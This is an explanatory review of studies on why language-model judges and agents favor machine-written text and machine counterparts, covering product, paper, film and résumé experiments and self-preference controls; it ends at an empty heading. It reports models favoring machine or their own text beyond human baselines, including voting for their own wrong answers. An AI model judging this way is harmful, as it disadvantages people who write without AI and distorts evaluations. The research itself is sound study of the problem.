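# Why AI agents favor machine-produced content and machine counterparts

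## Two kinds of favoritism and the proposed explanations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly recommend products, grade answers and deal with other parties on people's behalf. Researchers have found that many of them lean toward machines. They often pick machine-written text at a higher rate than people would, and they play some games differently when told that the other player is an AI. Favoritism here means any systematic tilt toward machine text or machine counterparts, whatever its cause and whether or not it is justified. A counterpart is the other player in a game or negotiation, human or machine.

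In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models acted as shopping assistants. For each of 109 products from an e-commerce site, a model saw two descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model, and had to recommend one without being told which was which. The models chose the machine-described product more often than people did.

In what economists call the trust game, one player holds $10 and may send any whole-dollar part of it to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to send back. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested language models as the sender and varied one line of the instructions, which described the other player as a person, a regular user of an AI assistant or an AI agent. A model that sends more to the AI agent than to the person favors machine counterparts.

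Content favoritism and counterpart favoritism can have quite different causes, even in the same model, because the agent has different information in each case. The assistant in the shop can judge only by wording, while the player in the trust game has a label and perhaps a record of past behavior, but no prose.

### Judges, agents and the two-way choice

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a profile sets the agent's identity and role, a memory stores what has happened, and a reasoning step combines both with the present situation. Agents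 in game experiments can be much simpler. In one study from *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), the agents see the rules and the results of earlier rounds and reply with a single number.

A judge is a language model asked to choose between texts or score them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because human evaluation is slow and expensive. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge's verdicts can be used to rank competing models and, as AI feedback, to train new ones (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026).

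Most evidence on content favoritism comes from two-way choices, in which a judge sees two texts and picks one. Laurito and colleagues tried to keep the facts in both texts equal. GPT-4 first extracted each product's features from the human description, leaving out the promotional prose, and the writing model then received only the title and the feature list. The judge replied in free text, a second query turned the reply into a choice, and the count excluded unclear replies. The result is the share of valid choices that went to the machine-described item, where 0.5 means no visible preference.

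A win rate near 50% doesn't rule out a preference, because the order of the items also affects judges' choices. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that takes the first item 80% of the time regardless of content. In the other 20%, it decides by content and picks the machine text nine times in ten. With each pair shown in both orders, the machine text wins only 58% of choices.

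Swapping the order keeps the habit from favoring either side, but the measured share still moves toward 0.5. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data of Laurito and colleagues and found that order decided 40% of the items in the median run with recorded positions. As a cautious remedy, Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the judge picks the same text in both orders, and call everything else a tie.

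### When a tilt is unjustified

A judge grading two essays is supposed to respond to the writing, but a shopping assistant is supposed to use the writing only for what it reveals about the product. In the test above, both descriptions concern the same item, so no single choice can be a mistake. But a consistent preference for one kind of prose would mislead the assistant when the products differed. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, describe this preference as a halo effect, in which a style of writing is mistaken for evidence about the product.

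In the letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) doubts that the preference for machine-written text is an error. Yu points out that human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished even when their substance is equal, and that a model trained to imitate effective communication may be rewarding effectiveness. Kulveit and colleagues reply that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers put real effort into their abstracts. Their better argument is based on the human baseline, which is how often people who don't know who wrote each text make the same choice as the judge model.

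If machine prose were a real sign of a better product, people should respond to it too. The rate at which people choose the machine-described item is therefore a plausible upper limit on what real merit can explain, and only the judge's excess over that rate counts as bias. This human baseline also separates a preference peculiar to models from an appeal that machine prose has for people as well. In this case the baseline comes from 13 research assistants, six for each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

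Even a larger panel would be an imperfect baseline, because people may share the judge's error. Fluent prose can mislead human buyers too, and a judge that agrees with them is then still wrong. A judge may also detect merits that people miss. Żatuchin cites work on tasks with checkable answers in which strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were correct. The human baseline is most informative for ordinary consumer choices, where a person's reaction is a sensible standard, and least informative where the judge has more relevant knowledge than the panel.

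### Payoffs, best replies and two sorts of game

For counterparts, the question of justification turns on the rules of the game. A payoff is what a player receives at the end, given everyone's moves. In the game that Long and Teplica used, each of two agents receives 10 points a round and puts some number *C* of them into a common pool. The pool, whose total is *T*, grows by a factor of 1.6 and is then split evenly, so each agent's payoff is

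(10 − *C*) + 1.6 × *T* / 2.

If one agent puts in 8 points and the other 2, the generous one ends the round with 10 and the other with 16. With only the two extreme moves, the payoffs are these (the row agent's first):

| | Other contributes 10 | Other contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes 10** | 16, 16 | 8, 18 |
| **Contributes 0** | 18, 8 | 10, 10 |

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular move by the other. Here each point in the pool returns only 0.8 to the agent who gave it, so the best reply is to give nothing, whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which each is a best reply to the rest. In this game, both agents give nothing and get 10 each, although they would get 16 each if both gave everything. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player's own interest leads to a result that is worse for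 all. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma.

In a coordination game, the players gain by matching. Suppose two agents each name one of two meeting places, and each earns 10 if they name the same one and nothing otherwise. Each agent's best choice is whichever place the other names. Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. In a variant called Battle of the Sexes, the players disagree about which place is better, but each would rather meet at the place it likes less than not meet.

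In a coordination game, a counterpart label (a statement, true or false, of who the other player is) can be information about what the other player will do, and a sensible player may act on it. In a single round of the social dilemma, the label cannot change the best reply, so a model that gives more to an AI than to a person must be pursuing something besides its own points, or have misread the game. A possible exception is an agent that believes it faces an exact copy of itself. It may reason that both will make the same move, in which case giving everything yields 16 points and giving nothing yields 10, but decision theorists disagree about whether that reasoning is sound. When the game is repeated, generosity now may also bring generosity later. Long and Teplica's agents played 20 rounds, and in the two-player games contributions moved by up to about four points when the agents were told,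 falsely, that the opponent was their own model, with some giving more and some giving less. None of the agents believed it was playing a person, so the result doesn't show whether they would treat a copy or another AI differently from a human.

Comparing models with human players is a poor way to test whether models favor machine counterparts. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a survey of such comparisons, lists an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, against 37% for people. That gap doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 cooperates more with machines than with people. Testing that requires comparing how the same model plays the same game when its counterpart is labeled as a human and when it is labeled as a machine.

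Even then, a change in how much a model sends does not prove that its beliefs have changed. Kumar and colleagues trained some copies of a model on documents that portray AI users as exploitative and others on documents that portray them as helpful. When the partner was an AI-assistant user with a record of ten generous exchanges, the first group sent $3.7 and the second about $8.6. Asked in a separate query how much they would get back if they sent the full $10, both groups expected roughly $15, so their forecasts cannot account for the difference in what they sent.

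### Six explanations

Machine text may simply be clearer, better organized, and more complete. Or its wording may be predictable to the judge, which may then mistake familiarity for quality. Researchers measure this predictability as perplexity, which is low when a given model can easily predict the text. A model may also recognize its own writing and favor it. A label that identifies an author or counterpart as AI may trigger group loyalty, which leads people to favor their own side even when a coin toss decides the teams. An agent may expect an AI to play more rationally than a person and adjust its own move. Finally, copies of a model may share conventions, so that each chooses the option the other also finds obvious.

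Better text and predictable wording can explain favoritism only when there is text to judge, while beliefs about rationality and shared conventions apply to games. Self-recognition and group loyalty can operate in both settings, since a model might recognize a copy of itself from its prose or its moves, and a label can identify an author or an opponent. All of these explanations can apply in a negotiation by message, because the counterpart is also a writer.

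Several of these explanations can apply to a single experiment. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) told models in a number-guessing game that they were playing humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". From the last phrase, a model can infer how clever its opponent is likely to be, that they are the same kind of system, and that they may think alike. Any of the three could lead it to guess lower. Similarly, when a model judges a product description it wrote itself, the description may at once be better, more predictable to the model and recognizable as its own.

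The causes come apart when someone intervenes. If only one of them were at work, the tilt should respond as follows.

| Explanation | Rewrite the text, same facts | Change the label | Replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text | Tilt disappears once the human text is as good | No effect | Little effect if the new judge reads as well |
| Predictable wording | Tilt follows the wording, even at equal quality | No effect | Depends on what the new judge finds predictable |
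| Self-recognition | Tilt fades as the author's traces go | Little effect while the traces remain | Tilt moves to the new judge's own text |
| Group loyalty | No effect | Tilt follows the label, true or false | Depends on the new model's training |
| Beliefs about rationality | Does not apply | Play changes with the expected skill | Depends on what the new model expects |
| Shared conventions | Does not apply | Little effect between real copies | Matching fails if the two players differ |

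In practice, interventions rarely isolate one cause, because rewriting a text usually changes its quality, predictability and traces of authorship together. The early evidence also suggests more than one cause. Among the studies Żatuchin reviews, one found that putting both answers into a single style cut judges' preference for their own by a third to a half, which leaves at least half of it unexplained. Another found that adding a "self" label changed scores even when the text stayed the same.

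Żatuchin argues that if each model prefers its own prose, tuning a text for one AI search engine hurts it with the others, whereas if the models share a taste, one text can suit them all. (He runs a company that measures how such engines describe brands, and he asks readers to weigh his analysis accordingly.) The difference matters even more to a seller who writes without a model's help. Yu asks whether to correct the judges or give people better access to writing tools. Writing tools would help if agents favor machine text because it is better or more predictable. They would not help a person whom an agent treats worse for being labeled "human", which would require withholding the label or retraining the agent.

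## Own text, related models' text or any model's text

A model judging text might favor all machine-written text, only its own, or text from its own model family (models from one developer or lineage, which share data or training methods). If it favors its own family, a seller choosing a model to write with needs to know whose model the buyer's assistant runs on. These possibilities are easily confused. Laurito and colleagues subtitled their 2024 preprint "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", but in the title of the published version the models favor "communications generated by large language models", which fits their data better.

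### Five writers and five judges

In the published experiments, Laurito and colleagues had five models both write and judge: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral and Qwen2.5 72B from Alibaba. Each judge compared every writer's text with the human one. Besides the 109 products, the items were 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For a paper, the writing model received the full text without the abstract and wrote a new abstract, and the judge recommended one of two papers for a literature review. The prompt set a word limit because without one the machine abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For a film, the writing model received only the title and the year, so it had to supply the plot from memory. The judge saw its summary beside one from Wikipedia and recommended which film to buy.

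The research assistants who served as the human baseline judged only texts by the two OpenAI models. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Machine text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% |

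The gap between models and people was largest for products, at 53 points. The models nearly always chose GPT-4's descriptions, while people mostly passed them over. For papers and films, both people and models tended to prefer GPT-4's text, but the models chose it more often, by 17 points for papers and 12 points for films. The models chose GPT-3.5's film summaries no more often than people did.

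The smaller gaps between models and people are also less certain. People could answer that they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose, and in the 2024 preprint Laurito and colleagues included the no-preference answers in the total when they calculated the human rate. Of about 320 human judgments on GPT-3.5's product descriptions, 94 favored the machine text, 185 favored the human text and 42 favored neither. Excluding the 42 raises the rate at which people chose machine text from 29% to 34%, still far below the models' 66%. On GPT-3.5's abstracts, excluding the no-preference answers raises it from 46% to 53%. If the published rates were calculated the same way, the 11-point gap on those abstracts could shrink by more than half.

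All five models date from 2023 and 2024. Neither the original experiment nor the later reanalysis of its data covers newer models, which may behave differently.

In an exchange of letters after publication, Yu objected to the comparison with discrimination by identity. The judges saw no labels showing who had written each text, so they might have been favoring surface regularities of style, which Yu calls overfitting to style. Kulveit and colleagues accept this as a possible description of the results. They keep the language of identity because it helps to explain the design and its consequences, and they argue that a seller who writes without a model loses out under either description. In answer to the suggestion that machine prose may simply be more effective, they say that the risk they set out to study is prose that is more effective only with AI readers.

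Laurito and colleagues also suggest that models may hold familiar social biases against signs of a writer's class, race or nationality, which human writing sometimes carries. A judge with those biases would favor text from any model, because machine text lacks such signs. Their data can't show how much of the preference comes from this.

### Calculating the own-model premium

The results for each kind of item form a table of 25 cells, one for each pairing of the five writers and five judges. Each cell gives the share of valid choices in which the judge preferred the writer's text to the human text. On the diagonal, the judge and the writer are the same model. Żatuchin rebuilt the three tables from the public records, 21,828 valid choices in all, and every cell matched the published value.

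A high rate of picking its own text over human text does not by itself show that a model favors its own text. Suppose model A picks its own text over human text 90% of the time and model B's text 60% of the time, while B picks A's text 85% of the time and its own 55%. Both judges pick A's text 30 points more often than B's, and A picks machine text five points more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. Those two differences account for all four rates, so self-preference isn't needed to explain them.

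Żatuchin separates these influences with an additive model:

share = overall mean + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium + remainder

The writer effect measures how attractive one model's text is to all judges, and the judge effect measures how much one judge likes model text in general. The own-model premium applies only when a model judges its own text. In a full table, the premium is the average for the judges' own texts minus the average for the other texts. Both averages include every model equally often as writer and as judge, so the writer and judge effects cancel. In the example, both averages are 72.5%, so the premium is zero.

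On products, the five diagonal cells average 0.788 and the other twenty average 0.775:

0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013

A judge therefore chose its own product descriptions about one percentage point more often than the other effects would predict. To see how often chance alone would produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways and recomputed the premium each time.

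| | Own text | Other models' text | Premium | Assignments with a premium at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 29 of 120 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 89 of 120 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 8 of 120 |
| All three together | | | +0.019 | 17 of 120 |

The 95% interval for the combined premium runs from −0.008 to 0.046, so the data are compatible both with no premium and with one of four or five points. Żatuchin also checked which judge most favored the text in each of the 15 combinations of writer and kind of item. It was the writer's own model in four cases, compared with three expected by chance.

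The models' shared preference is far larger than the premium. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the judges' range was 55% to 76%, compared with 29% for people. Even the upper end of the interval for the premium is only about a tenth of the gap between judges and people on GPT-4's descriptions. The result bears on Żatuchin's own business, but anyone can recompute it from the public counts.

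The films come closest to an own-model effect, and their premium would be highly significant in a conventional analysis that counts every choice as separate evidence. Żatuchin rejects that analysis because the cells vary much more than such a count allows. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three separate runs, the share for GPT-4's text was 54%, 66% and 70%, while the number of replies without a valid choice rose from 22 to 142. Even thousands of choices give little certainty if the rates vary this much between runs, so treating each cell as one observation is safer.

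An average across five models can also hide differences between them, because a judge that favors its own text and a judge that marks its own text down would cancel out. Żatuchin cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight preferred their own text and nine preferred the other model's. A small average premium therefore doesn't show that a particular judge is impartial toward its own text.

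### The résumé experiments

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report that models strongly prefer résumés they have written themselves, which seems to contradict Żatuchin's conclusion. They used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models came into wide use. Nine models each read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Acting as a screener, each model then compared only its own summary with the job seeker's and chose the stronger candidate.

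Xu and colleagues measure the gap between how often the judge picks its own text and how often it picks the other. Because each pair has one winner, a gap of 82 points means that the judge's own text won 91% of the time and lost 9%. After adjusting for measurable features such as length, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé, they found a gap of 67 to 82 points for the larger models in the latest version of the paper. The range in the October 2025 conference abstract was 68 to 92. The gap was 28 points for the smaller Mistral-7B and about 12 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters showed no preference.

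These figures don't establish that judges prefer their own text, because the competing text was always written by a person. A judge that favored any machine-written text would produce similar figures. In the product data of Laurito and colleagues, the judges preferred their own descriptions to the human ones by about 58 points on the gap measure, but they also preferred the other four models' descriptions to the human ones by 55.

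Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each compare their own summaries with those of the other two models. Positive numbers in the table are gaps in favor of the judge's own text. The last column shows the result of applying the paper's formula to its adjusted estimates.

| Judge | Competing writer | Gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 |
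| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | +69 | +16 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | +45 | +5 |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o did so by a wider margin. One would expect this if both models found DeepSeek the better writer.

The table lists each pair of writers twice, once with each writer as the judge. Averaging the gaps therefore cancels any advantage a writer has with both judges and leaves an estimate of the own-model effect. The unadjusted gaps average 16 points, equivalent to a win rate of 58%, where 50% would be neutral. The gaps adjusted for tone and grammar average only 2 points, but this may be too low, because the adjustment can also remove part of a judge's preference for its own style.

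How to interpret the unadjusted average depends on Llama's behavior. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both ranked Llama's summaries far below their own, while Llama was close to indifferent. Llama may have favored its own weaker text just enough to offset the difference in quality, or it may hardly distinguish one machine summary from another, in which case the average overstates self-preference. The second reading is plausible because a close relative, Llama 3.1 70B, took whichever product came first in 73% of the choices that Laurito and colleagues recorded. Three models are too few to determine which reading is correct.

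Xu and colleagues also hired 18 annotators, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to pick their own summaries even over human ones that the annotators had judged better, which is evidence of an unjustified bias toward machine text. In the comparisons between models, none of the own-text effects was significant when measured against the human verdicts, but the estimates are very imprecise. For Llama against GPT-4o, the interval runs from −22 to +47 points.

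To measure the effect of this preference, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. A judge model received ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and five with its own summaries for the same candidates, and chose four. Candidates with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. This suggests that applicants who write without AI help may be at a disadvantage. The simulation included no applicants who used a different company's model from the employer's, so it provides little evidence about them.

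Xu and colleagues designed two remedies to counter self-recognition. Telling the judge not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé cut Llama's gap from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 72 to 60. Letting two small, nearly neutral models vote alongside the judge brought all three gaps down to between 23 and 30 points. But both remedies would also reduce a general preference for AI text, because the instruction covers all AI writing, not just the judge's own, and outvoting a judge weakens any bias it has.

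### When own text repeats own belief

Żatuchin applied the same calculation to *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models use documents, and found a larger own-model effect. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) answered questions using two passages, one from a search and one written by one of the four models. The readers' average preference for the model-written passage was 0.595 when they had written it themselves and 0.447 when another model had, a difference of 0.148. None of the other 23 ways of assigning readers to writers gave a larger difference.

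In this experiment, however, a model's own text also reflects what it already believes. Suppose a model has the wrong year for the opening of a bridge and writes a passage giving that year. When it later has to answer from that passage and a search result with the right year, it follows the passage. It might have followed anyone's passage that gave the same year just as readily. As Żatuchin notes, authorship and agreement with the model's beliefs are a single variable here, so the table can't show which of them causes the preference.

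Żatuchin contrasts this with the data of Laurito and colleagues, where the human and machine texts describe the same item from the same facts. That is true of the products and papers but not of the films, because the writing models were given only a title and a year. A model judging its own summary was therefore judging its own recollection of the plot. This might explain why the own-model premium was largest for films, but that is a conjecture, and the film premium may be noise. The experiment is easy to repeat with the plot supplied to every writer, and if the conjecture is right, the premium should fall.

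### Text from related models

Tan and colleagues' table also includes two pairs of related models, two GPT models and two Llama models. Readers' lean toward a relative's passage averaged 0.555, against 0.393 for a passage from the other family. Their lean toward their own passages was only slightly higher, at 0.595. Most of the apparent own-model effect is therefore shared by the whole family. It may also reflect shared beliefs, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar claims.

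The shopping, paper and film data include only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Żatuchin added a family term to his statistical model, it was slightly negative for all three kinds of item and −0.022 overall, meaning that these two models judged each other's text a little less favorably than the rest of the table would predict. One pair is limited evidence, and the two models also differ greatly in ability, which may hide any effect of their being related.

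Better evidence comes from designs in which no judge scores its own output. Żatuchin summarizes two from 2026. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as both writers and judges. They compared how related and unrelated judges rated texts from the same family, so that differences in writing quality between families would not affect the result. Related judges were more favorable by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues had nine judges assess five models' answers to clinical questions, with physicians' judgments as the reference. Judges favored related models by 6.6 points among the GPT models and by 11.5 points among Google's Gemma models.

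Those effects are larger than the own-model premium in the shopping data, even though the judges had no text of their own to favor. So the choice of judge can matter even when a model isn't favoring its own text. Li and colleagues also found that judges favor models related to them, a pattern they call preference leakage.

Related models also complicate the calculation of an own-model premium. If they count as "other" models, a family effect raises the average for that group and makes the premium look smaller. In Tan and colleagues' data, the premium is 0.148 when related models count as others and about 0.20 when only unrelated models do. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the effect of everything a model has in common with its family.

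### Where the findings part

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge's own text is compared with. The résumé study's main figures come from comparisons with human writing, so they include the preference for machine text that all the judges share. When the alternative is another model's text, the judge's preference for its own text is smaller and varies by judge. It grows again when the text expresses the judge's own beliefs, as in question answering.

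The judge's instructions also matter. In a study that Żatuchin cites, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) found self-preference when the prompt asked models to judge style, but none when the models had to answer factual questions from retrieved passages. This seems at odds with the strong preference in the data of Tan and colleagues, whose readers were also answering questions. One possible reason is that the passages in Tan and colleagues' study contradicted each other, so readers could use their prior beliefs to choose between them.

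Commercial AI search engines seem to share most of their preferences about web content. Wu and colleagues, whose results Żatuchin also reports, derived rules for the web content that engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer. Between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three, and the increment specific to one engine was 1% to 8%. This suggests that a site owner who writes for one engine will mostly be writing for the others. The rules cover web content in general, so they don't measure a preference for machine text over human text.

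## Whether the machine text is simply better

A judge that picks machine-written text may be right to do so, because the text may be clearer than its rival or contain fewer mistakes. Alternatively, the judge may be unable to tell which text is better, and its errors may look like a preference in the totals. Either possibility would undercut the claim that judges are biased. Researchers have examined both possibilities most closely in studies of self-preference, where a judge rates its own model's text above other text of equal quality.

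A strong model that prefers its own answers may simply be grading well, so its win rate for its own text doesn't show whether it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias as the gap between how often a judge picks its own answers and how often neutral judges pick them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a study of ten judges, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own work and the scores it gave others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's work near the top. After controlling for quality and for differences between judges, the study found no significant self-preference among the ten judges on any scored dimension.

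### Tasks with a right answer

Neutral judges are usually language models too, and may share the preferences of the judge being tested. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, a large set of multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programs that could be tested. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from very small models to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

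The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Most of this preference was justified. When exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, its answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. A Llama model of similar size reached 95.2%, and on the other two tasks these large models scored between 81% and 89%.

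Such percentages make a strong model look like a fairer judge than it is. A model that is right in 95 of 100 disagreements will be justified 95% of the time even if it always votes for itself. A harder test uses only the cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other one is right. On this test, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer in 86% of the mathematics cases and 73% of the factual ones. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and they found more of it in stronger models, although stronger models also make fewer mistakes.

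A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it favors its own text, or because the misunderstanding that produced that answer also makes other wrong answers look right.

### Errors that look like loyalty

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) introduces a control to separate these two causes. The paper compares the judge to a student taking an exam. A student who cannot solve a problem will probably also do badly when asked to pick the solution from a list, whoever wrote the options.

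1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. An answer key decides this where there is one, and neutral models decide it for open-ended tasks.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over the reference.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than that reference. Put them in place of the judge's answer, one at a time, and record the probability again.
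4. Subtract the average from step 3 from the probability in step 2.

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

Only the excess counts as self-preference, because in step 3 the judge has no text of its own to prefer. A judge that picks answers at random votes for its own wrong answers half the time, which the earlier measure would record as a harmful self-preference of 50%. But it also votes for other models' wrong answers half the time, so its excess is zero.

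Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments from four earlier papers with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the old method measured. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative bias. The table gives some of the individual results. The rate of votes for matched answers is the rate for the judge's own answers minus the excess.

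| Judge and task | Inferior answers | Votes for own | Votes for matched answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 50 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
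| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The reduction in bias varied widely by judge and by task. When a judge was harder on its own inferior answers than on other models', as Llama 3.1 8B was in mathematics, the reduction exceeded 100% and raised the average. Qwen2.5 72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured bias after the control on all three tasks with checkable answers. The control removed almost all of the apparent bias in mathematics, 83% in translation and 68% in a test of truthfulness.

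A result that loses statistical significance under this control is also weak evidence that the bias is absent, because good models give few wrong answers to study. Qwen2.5 7B showed an excess of 9.4 points in mathematics, but with only 29 inferior answers the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The control could easily miss a bias of that size in a single judge.

Two answers that both lose to the same reference may still differ in quality. For example, one may contain a slip in the last line while the other makes no sense. To check whether this mattered, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that reached the same wrong result as the judge, and found much the same pattern with wider margins of error. This restriction also rules out the judge's belief in its result as an explanation for voting for its own answer, because that belief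 supports both answers equally.

The two papers disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict is a remedy. In Chen and colleagues' study, judges that reasoned at length voted less often for their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges but raised the excess for several Qwen models.

### Pairs of equal quality and verified corrections

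Another approach is to have judges compare only texts already rated equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others that counted as equal, seeing each pair in both orders. The study measured a model's bias as the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written by other models.

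The judges split almost evenly between favoring and disfavoring their own answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both presentation orders for 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −23 points. Llama 3.2 3B's neutral result means little because the model almost never gave the same verdict in both orders, so it had hardly any preference to measure.

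The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the test would usually miss a bias of less than four points in a single judge. The matching is a larger source of doubt. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference permitted within a pair. Yang and colleagues picked out 1,000 answers that were hard to tell apart and had three experts sort them by quality. The experts disagreed with the scores on about one pair in five.

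The baseline also doesn't correct for stylistic preferences, although Yang and colleagues intended it to. In a pair from two other models, either answer can serve as the target, so the baseline by definition equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict twice. It therefore corrects only for judges that give inconsistent verdicts. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would count as favoring itself, even if it would choose anyone's long answer just as readily.

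In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models favor their own writing, using a task that left almost no room for taste. A model wrote a draft under instructions that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When the program found a broken instruction, the researchers produced an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family that had not written the draft judged the same edit.

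In the largest trial, four mid-tier models rejected 15.3% of valid fixes to their own drafts, while the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there is no sign that writers defend their own text. When writers rejected a fix, they named a flaw in the edit in 38 of 39 cases.

Guey and Bougault say that with only 85 drafts they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The outside models also differed greatly in strictness, which weakens the comparison. Writers' rejection rates stayed between 14% and 18%, while outsiders' ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they judged, so a stubborn writer could look lenient beside a strict outsider. Accepting a correction is also a different task from choosing between two essays, so the result is weak evidence about cases where quality is a matter of opinion.

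The evidence for self-preference is stronger when it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, because a model can't gain an advantage there just by writing well. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, including their own. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 1.22 positions on average, with individual judges ranging from 0.32 to 2.94. The two GPT judges favored themselves most, although their answers came only second and fourth in overall quality.

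The medical result still doesn't show that the judges favored their own writing as such, since a medical answer also expresses its author's beliefs, as the passages in Tan and colleagues' experiment did. The result also depends on the measure. One of the GPT judges ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competitors, but by raw scores it seemed to mark itself down more than any other judge did. Raw scores are hard to compare across judges because some score more strictly than others.

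### Whether people are the right standard

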